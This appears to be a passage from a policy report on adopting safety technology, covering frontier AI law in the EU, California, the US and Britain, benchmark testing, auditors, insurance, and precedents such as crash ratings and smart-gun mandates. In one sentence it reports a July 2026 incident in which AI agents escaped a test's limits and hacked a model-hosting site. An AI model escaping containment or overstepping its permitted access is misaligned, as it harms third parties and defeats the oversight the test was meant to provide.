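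The European Union has gone furthest in turning such promises into law. Since August 2025 its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for developers of the most powerful ones. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess serious risks before release, report serious incidents and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It must still comply with the Act and show that it does by other means.

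California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. This makes the Seoul promise compulsory. SB 53 resembles goal-setting law, except that the company largely sets its own goal, so a cautious framework exposes it to more legal risk than a vague one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for counting as large, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue, a fifteenth of the European percentage. California still has to settle much of how the law works in practice, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI policy well beyond its borders.

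### Marks on AI-generated content

A mark on AI-generated content helps people recognise it. The mark may be a visible label, a record attached to the file, or a watermark, which is a hidden pattern in the content. To watermark text, the software slightly favours certain words according to a secret key, and a detector with the same key counts those words.

Suppose chance alone would make half the words in a text favoured ones. A detector can identify a 200-word text with 130 favoured words with fair confidence, because chance would produce at least that many in fewer than one in 50,000 texts. A 20-word message with 13 favoured words has the same proportion, but chance would produce at least that many about 13% of the time. A short message is therefore almost impossible to identify this way.

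Google tested its text watermark on about 20 million answers from its Gemini chatbot, and users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. This is good evidence that watermarks don't make the product worse for users. It doesn't show that they reduce fraud or deception, which depends on whether people check for the marks. A missing mark also proves little, because editing or sharing a file can remove the mark, and some models never add one.

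The AI Act's requirement that synthetic sound, images, video and text carry machine-readable marks began to apply in August 2026, with a short extension for systems already on sale. California's legislature set the same start date for its own law, which covers images, video and sound but not text, and requires large providers to offer a free detection tool. Much as with automatic braking, companies promised to develop the technology, some did, and legislators then required it. The result is less impressive because a mark is of little use unless websites and readers look for it, whereas automatic braking protects a car's driver even if other cars lack it.

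### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

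The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a company could meet every deadline and still release a model that its auditor has never examined. The carmakers' promise on braking was more specific, since it included a test and a percentage.

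The accord says its steps might later become law, but on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. In December 2025 he had already ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

One federal proposal is the Frontier Act. In October 2026 Politico published another draft bill, which Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted that it was better than no law, because it would override so much state law. Anthropic said the wording on state law was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. Neither proposal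 had become law by early December.

Microsoft, which is not one of the accord's six companies, went further in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) by calling for a law that requires government testing of the most advanced models before release. A company may support a rule because it is worried, because it expects a harsher one, or because the rule would burden its competitors more, so it is more informative to ask whether the rule would require the company to do something it doesn't already do. Compulsory testing would, since a company could no longer decline to submit a model.

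### Guardrails for growth

Britain has no law specifically on the safety of frontier AI. In September the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the government to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), cited a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

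A different committee answered in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's work but points out that it is not a regulator. The committee concludes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. It identifies ten gaps:

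1. no definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds
2. no legal power to obtain access to models
3. no independent verification of companies' safety claims
4. too little control over training, containment and companies' internal use of models before release
5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release
6. no compulsory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt a model's use
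8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. inadequate liability and redress
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

Most of these powers and duties are routine in the regulation of aircraft and nuclear plants. The FAA, for instance, can demand evidence before an airliner flies and ground it afterwards. The eighth has no close equivalent, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and run the model, and the developer cannot recall it as a carmaker recalls a car.

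The ninth gap also matters outside frontier AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) says that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. Liability theory suggests that passing it on would weaken safeguards, because the developer can usually prevent a fault more cheaply than the customer.

The business committee also wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm, similar to the duty in the 1974 Act that governs British workplaces. Courts interpret that Act using recognised good practice, which industry and HSE have built up over decades, but developers would write most of the first version of good practice for frontier AI. The committee admits that no single approach will be enough, and that American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction make most of the leading models.

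### The case for voluntary work

Voluntary testing started quickly. AISI and its American counterpart published results from joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, about a year after AISI began. A law would probably have taken longer to pass and might have specified tests that soon became obsolete.

Companies also have most of the expertise. Regulators can hire their own experts, as AISI has done despite paying less than the private sector, but people then move both ways between government and industry. In her letter, Onwurah called it "a clear conflict of interest" for the chair of ARIA, a public research funder, to keep that post while taking a lobbying job with Anthropic.

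The argument for secrecy is the strongest of the three. A company will hand over a half-finished filter more readily if the tester won't publish its faults or fine the company for them. Airlines and pilots share embarrassing data with the FAA on similar terms. But the FAA can also ground aircraft, and it can make rules when persuasion fails. The airline example therefore supports protecting what companies disclose, but it is a weak argument against giving AISI legal powers, as long as companies don't face penalties merely for being honest.

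Legal powers may well lead companies, to some extent, to treat testers as inspectors, sending lawyers to meetings and disclosing the minimum. This is the most plausible objection to such powers, but the voluntary system has a similar weakness, since the companies stopped sharing models in September without any such law.

### How frontier AI differs from older industries

Six companies signed the White House accord, compared with 20 carmakers in the braking promise and about 40 railways that had to install train control. A small group should find it easier to agree, and officials can watch each member more closely. But a company that stays out can also do more damage than in the car industry, where automatic brakes still work if other cars lack them. If five developers filter requests about biological weapons and a sixth publishes an equally capable model without a filter, an attacker will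 use the unfiltered model.

The technology also changes much faster. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, with the newest models well ahead of that trend. European committees took 38 months to deliver their first standard under the AI Act. At Narayan's rate, the tasks would become about 190 times longer over that period. A standard that described a particular filter would probably be out of date on publication, but a duty to test and report might last. On the other hand, better AI safeguards can spread faster than car safety features, which take decades to spread as owners replace their old cars.

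People disagree about which harms from AI to count. Aviation's safety team can rank dangers by the deaths they cause, and NHTSA could compare the cost of better brakes with the injuries they prevent. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The human rights committee concentrates on discrimination and privacy, while much of AISI's published testing concerns hacking and biological misuse. A model could do well on one set of concerns and badly on the other. Without an agreed measure of harm, a regulator can't easily say whether a filter prevents enough harm to justify the harmless requests it refuses.

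There is also no long accident record. Suppose developers had run 20 frontier models for a year each without a catastrophe. Even if every model carried the same independent risk, that record would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a risk of up to 14% per model per year. The next model will be more capable than those 20, so its risk may be higher.

Near misses are more common than accidents, and regulators can learn from them sooner, as they do in aviation. The incidents of summer 2026 led companies to change their practices and politicians to ask for more powers, without the deaths that preceded the laws on train control and collision avoidance. California and the European Union now require developers to report some incidents. The British government still relies largely on voluntary reports from companies.

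## Proposals for speeding adoption, tested against precedent

The simplest proposal for speeding adoption is to test every product in the same way and publish the results. A contractor choosing between two digger cameras usually has little information beyond the suppliers' own accuracy figures, and a company choosing between two AI models finds it similarly hard to learn whose safeguards are harder to get past.

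### Shared tests and published ratings

The obvious precedent is the crash-test ratings that IIHS, funded by insurers, has published since 1995, which grade cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate that better results in IIHS's front, side and roof tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024, worth $538 billion. Insurers had given IIHS and its sister organisation $600 million, so the estimated benefit was nearly 900 times the cost.

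The researchers first compared death rates in good-rated cars and other cars. They then calculated how many people would have died if the share of good-rated cars had never risen. Suppose 1,000 people die in side crashes in a year, a good rating cuts the risk by 40%, and the share of good-rated cars has risen from 20% to 80%. At the old share, 1,353 people would have died, so the researchers would credit the ratings with saving 353 lives.

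This credits IIHS with the whole rise, although carmakers would surely have built some stronger cars anyway. The researchers also work for IIHS, and they did not adjust for the driver's age or the car's weight. In federal crash samples, a belted driver's risk of serious injury or death in a frontal crash was 1.66% in cars from before 1990 and 1.39% in cars from 2010 or later, a difference that could be due to chance.

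The cost figure leaves out what buyers paid for stronger cars. If they paid an extra $100 for each of about 400 million cars, the total cost would be around $40 billion, and the benefit would be about 13 times that. Even if the ratings caused only a tenth of the improvement, they would still have saved nearly 5,000 people.

Ratings don't need the industry's consent, because a tester can buy the product. Consumer Federation of America (2019) reports that American cars did best in the government's first crash ratings, yet American carmakers spent millions trying to stop the programme while Japanese ones redesigned their cars. A test house could likewise hire diggers and buy cameras. It could also test any AI model on public sale, though it would need the developer's help to test one before release. In January 2026 the British government backed a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical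 Laboratory, which maintains the country's measurement standards (Think Digital Partners, *NPL to lead new centre for AI measurement*, 2026).

The main danger is that suppliers will tune their products to the test. A camera trained on the published test pictures could pass and still miss people on a real site.

### A simulation of secret tests

Testers can keep some of a test's questions or pictures secret. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated how this would affect a market for AI models over 40 months. The simulation has six developers, an evaluator that publishes scores, 51 groups of customers, four kinds of funder, a regulator and a news outlet. Each developer's product has a skill level in each of six areas, such as coding, knowledge and safety. A benchmark, or standard test, gives each area a weight, and the product's score is the weighted average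 of its skill levels plus some noise. A language model made the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator in some runs, and fixed rules determined them in others.

The researchers measured the gap between a product's score on each of 13 benchmarks and how well it served the customers whose needs that benchmark matched best. When they made every benchmark secret, the gap shrank on ten benchmarks and widened on three. It widened on the same three in all ten main runs with a language model.

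They widened because the secret version of each test weighted the skills differently. Suppose a model scores 0.5 for medical knowledge and 0.8 for reasoning. A public clinical test that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35% would score it 0.605. If the secret version weights them at 45% and 55%, the score rises to 0.665, although the model is no more useful to a doctor. When the secret tests kept the public weights, the pattern disappeared.

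Dave and colleagues built this difference in weights into the simulation without checking whether real benchmarks have it. In the rule-based runs, 93% to 96% of the change came from scoring the same products with different weights, and hardly any came from developers changing what they worked on. The main result therefore follows almost directly from the assumed weights, although the simulation did determine which skills ended up strong. The simulation also assumes that customers follow public scores, that a formula captures their satisfaction, and that no developer enters or leaves the market. Dave and colleagues present the results as hypotheses, not forecasts. They outline ways to simulate disclosure rules and audits of safety promises, but they did not run those simulations.

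Given this result, a secret test for digger cameras should use new pictures but keep the published mix of kneeling workers, dust and low sun.

### Who pays the tester

Regulators have too few staff to test everything, so governments hope that private firms will do much of the testing. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, says that Britain has a larger AI assurance market, relative to its economy, than the United States, Germany or France, but that its firms struggle to find skilled people and keep up with the technology. In a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, the government promised a skills framework, a fund for new methods, and a consortium to work towards an assurance profession. The fund is worth £11 million, according to *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that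 BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the work on professional standards, while techUK leads the industry advisory group. techUK represents technology companies, many of which will pay for audits.

Some American proposals would give private testers more power. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, proposed letting the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Supporters of these independent verification organisations want the government to set the results AI systems must achieve, and the private bodies to compete on how to check them. This could bring in expertise that no agency can afford. But if developers choose their certifier, lenient certifiers will get more business.

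Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported figures just under the legal limit when actual pollution was higher. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly chose some factories for a different system, in which auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central pool, and other engineers repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution.

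Under the White House accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Companies could instead pay into a pool and let a public body pick the auditor. Assigning auditors at random is harder when only a handful of firms can test a frontier model, but repeat checks by AISI or its American counterpart would still help.

Testers can also make their scores less reliable by selling extra attempts. Dave and colleagues note that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, before releasing Llama 4. They simulated an evaluator that charged for repeated submissions and early access, and its scores moved slightly further from customers' satisfaction. This is very weak evidence because they compared only two pairs of runs with a language model, but the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate any product's quality.

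### Insurance discounts and conditions

Insurers could give firms a reason to buy safety devices when the firms would otherwise bear too little of the harm from accidents. Boiler inspection is the classic precedent. Steam boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century, and from 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company sold insurance together with regular inspections. It could refuse to cover a boiler that its inspectors thought dangerous. Many American states later made inspection compulsory and let insurers' inspectors do it. It is uncertain exactly how many explosions the company prevented, because careful owners were probably more likely to sign up and boilers were improving anyway.

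Boilers exploded often enough, and for few enough reasons, that inspectors could learn what to look for. Insurers have much less evidence about digger cameras. Suppose one digger in 2,000 causes a £500,000 claim each year, so the expected cost is £250 per digger. If a camera halves the risk, the insurer can afford a discount of at most £125 a year. That won't persuade a firm to pay £800 a year for a camera, and the insurer would need claims data from diggers with and without cameras to be sure of even the £125. Refusing to insure diggers without cameras would be far more persuasive, but a competitor could win the customer by dropping the condition.

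According to techUK, insurers already consider a firm's AI assurance when they decide on cover. But they have almost no record of serious losses from frontier AI. One faulty model could also cause claims from thousands of customers on the same day, whereas boiler explosions mostly happened one at a time. The largest harms would exceed what any insurer could pay. Insurers can reasonably price ordinary failures, such as a chatbot giving a customer bad advice, but are unlikely to price the risk of a pandemic correctly. They may achieve more by jointly funding research, as they did with crash ratings.

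### Public purchasing and grants

A contractor that pays for cameras may lose a bid to one that doesn't. A public client can prevent this by requiring cameras from every bidder, and taxpayers then cover most of the cost through higher prices. In the mid-1980s the US government's purchasing agency ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver airbags, when carmakers said there was no demand. The order gave Ford a production run and experience on the road, and airbags became standard on many cars within a few years. Court rulings and the new federal rule also pushed carmakers toward airbags, so the purchase probably helped but was not the only cause.

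Governments could also refuse to buy AI models whose safeguards no outsider has tested. This should work best for ordinary office software, where governments are large customers. It will have little effect on developers that give their models away.

Grants address a different obstacle, companies' reluctance to pay for research that competitors can copy. UKRI's *£19 million to accelerate trustworthy and responsible AI* announced funding for more than 116 British businesses and research organisations, or about £160,000 each. The projects ranged from safer transport to language models for customer service, so only part of the money paid for safety in the narrow sense. AISI's Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15 million, focuses more closely on safeguards by funding research into keeping advanced AI under human control. Grants can produce new methods, but developers may still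 decide not to use them.

### Protection from lawsuits

Firms may avoid a device if its recordings could be used against them, or if fitting it does not reduce their legal risk. SB 813 would have offered developers of certified models a defence in some injury cases. The closest precedent is the SAFETY Act, which Congress passed in 2002 to encourage anti-terrorism technology after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Act limits what victims of a terrorist attack can claim from sellers of approved products, who must carry insurance up to that limit. Many companies have applied, which suggests that they value the protection. Courts have rarely had to apply the limits, so there is little evidence on how the limits affect victims.

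Critics object that such protection takes money from injured people. It can also discourage cheaper precautions. The firm from the theory section has a 2% yearly risk of a £20 million accident and bears 30% of the harm. A device would halve the risk for £100,000 a year. Suppose a fence would also halve it, for £50,000. Without legal protection, the firm buys the fence because it cuts expected claims from £120,000 to £60,000. The fence and the remaining claims are then expected to cost the firm £110,000 in total.

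If the law now frees any firm with the device from all claims, the firm replaces the fence with the device, because £100,000 is less than £110,000. The risk is still 1%, safety costs twice as much, and victims get nothing from the firm.

A law could avoid some of this by protecting a firm only if it also took other reasonable precautions, or by creating a fund for victims. Since the 1980s, an American tax on vaccines has funded payments to people injured by them, while manufacturers have had substantial protection from lawsuits. Protecting incident reports is easier to justify than protecting the firm from claims. In American aviation, people report their mistakes if the regulator promises not to punish them, and a victim can still sue using other evidence. For frontier AI, where developers know far more than anyone else about how a safeguard failed, wide immunity would remove one of the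 few outside pressures on them.

### New Jersey's smart-gun law

A government that doubts whether a technology is ready can pass a mandate that takes effect only once a working product exists. In principle, inventors then know they will have a market, and nobody is forced to buy something that doesn't work. New Jersey tried this in 2002 with smart guns, which fire only for an authorised user. Under its law, shops in the state could sell only smart handguns starting 30 months after one went on sale anywhere in the United States.

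Gun owners therefore had a reason to stop the first sale. In 2014 one shop in California and another in Maryland announced that they would stock the Armatix iP1, a German pistol that worked only near a special watch. Both dropped the plan after many angry calls, and the Maryland owner reported death threats, according to MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014). Loretta Weinberg, the law's main sponsor, admitted that it had become an obstacle. She offered to repeal the mandate if the National Rifle Association promised not to obstruct the technology, but got no reply.

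In 2019 New Jersey replaced the ban on ordinary handguns with a much milder rule. Under the rule, according to the New Jersey Legislature's *Statement to Senate, No. 101* (2019), a commission would set performance standards and keep a list of approved smart guns. An independent laboratory or the state police would test each model. Within 60 days of the first model's approval, every gun shop would have to stock at least one approved smart gun. The commission approved its standards in June 2023, according to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission (PHAC)*.

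Even this deterred the leading manufacturer, Biofire, whose gun recognises its owner's face and fingerprint. The company told The Trace (2023) that it would never apply for the list, because forcing shops to stock its gun would turn them against it. SawStop, by contrast, supported a mandate for table saws, perhaps because it held the patents and the rule would have hurt its competitors far more than its dealers.

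By June 2026 three smart guns were on sale in the United States. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026) notes that progress roughly coincided with the end of New Jersey's original mandate and takes this as evidence that the mandate had backfired. The threats in 2014 are better evidence of that, because the timing has other explanations, such as fingerprint and face sensors becoming much better and cheaper. The law also can't have been the only obstacle, because no major gunmaker has announced a smart gun since the original mandate ended. The guns cost about $1,000 or more, and some buyers fear that the electronics will fail when they need to shoot. The iP1 was also a poor product, since a magnet could defeat its lock.

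New Jersey erred by letting one seller's decision trigger a ban on everyone else's product. A better trigger would be an independent finding that several unrelated suppliers meet a standard, whether or not they have applied. The ban should also wait until there are enough suppliers to keep prices down. Otherwise the rule may favour whichever technology comes first. The Regulatory Horizons Council's *Closing the gap* (2022) says that makers of compact fluorescent bulbs influenced the ban on old-fashioned light bulbs, and that the ban then delayed the better LED.

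The same problem could arise with AI safeguards. If a law required every developer to match the best filter any company had announced, companies would have good reason to keep quiet about their best ones. A government tester would have to measure the filters itself, and in Britain AISI still cannot demand access to them.

### How far the aviation analogy goes

Some politicians would like to adopt another industry's whole safety system. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, wrote on 17 September 2026 that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, which has thousands of standards and rules. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports her argument that without the assurance these provide, neither passengers nor crew would board, and the industry would never have grown. She said safeguards for advanced AI need more research and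 testing.

Safety can help an industry grow, as Teo argues. Airlines lose customers if they seem dangerous, because passengers die when an airliner crashes. But the victims of a failed AI safeguard may never have been the developer's customers, so the need to keep users' trust gives developers a weaker reason to protect them.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, collects broader objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology. Critics point out that AI has uses across the economy, private companies do much of the research, software is hard to detect, people disagree about the risks, and the technology is changing fast and unpredictably. Several of these objections also apply to comparisons with aviation. A regulator can approve an airliner for stated weights, speeds and weather, but nobody can list everything that people will do with a general-purpose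 model.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases differ, because we can learn from finding out why an old policy would fail. This is a good reason to study precedents, but it gives little support for copying them. Hatz also left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or making recommendations for AI, so the review was likely to find mostly authors who thought the comparison worthwhile.

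The analogy fits AI-based safety tools better. A digger camera, for example, has one job, works in a limited range of conditions and can fail in only a few ways, so testers can check it much as they would check aircraft equipment.

### From shared test to mandate for the digger camera

HSE, CPA and the large contractors could start with one shared test based on the grid in CPA's draft, repeated in rain, dust, fog and low sun, with a limit on false alarms. Requiring at most three misses in 153 tests would be better than requiring none in 59. Either rule would show 95% detection with 95% confidence, but a camera that detects 99% of people would pass the longer test about 93% of the time and the shorter one just over half the time. Suppliers would pay into a pool, HSE would choose the test house, and the results would be public. The next stage should begin once at least two unrelated suppliers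 pass in every condition.

The second stage is a randomised trial, in which a random half of the sites switch on the alarms after a silent month. If people walk into the danger zones 20 times a month on an average site, with a standard deviation of 10 after adjusting for the silent month, the trial would need about 44 sites in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction. Contractors and insurers could share the cost, with some public money because everyone can use the result. The alarms should pass only if the reduction lasts a year, since drivers may get used to them, and if few drivers switch the cameras off. If the alarms make no difference, contractors should spend the money on fences instead.

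If the trial succeeds, public clients can require cameras that pass the test, and insurers can offer discounts or set conditions. Contractors would pool records of near misses and injuries, with a promise that nobody will use the clips to discipline workers for honest mistakes. This stage would show what the cameras cost in ordinary use and whether a third or fourth supplier enters the market. HSE could then name the cameras as good practice for the machines with the worst blind spots. Under the 1974 Act, a contractor without them would have to show that it had controlled the risk equally well by other means.

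A mandate would need stronger evidence on costs. Suppose cameras on every digger would prevent two of the roughly 22 deaths a year from moving vehicles, and each camera costs £500 a year. If preventing a death is valued at about £2 million, the benefit would be £4 million a year before counting injuries, enough to justify cameras on at most 8,000 machines. The case for requiring them on every small digger would depend on the pooled injury data, while a rule for large excavators might be easier to justify.

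The government should make the mandate a performance standard, so that radar or a later invention could also meet it. The mandate should apply to new machines first, take effect on a fixed date, and require a new test after any major software update. If nearly every large excavator already has a good camera by then, HSE could skip the mandate and send its inspectors to sites where excavators still lack one.
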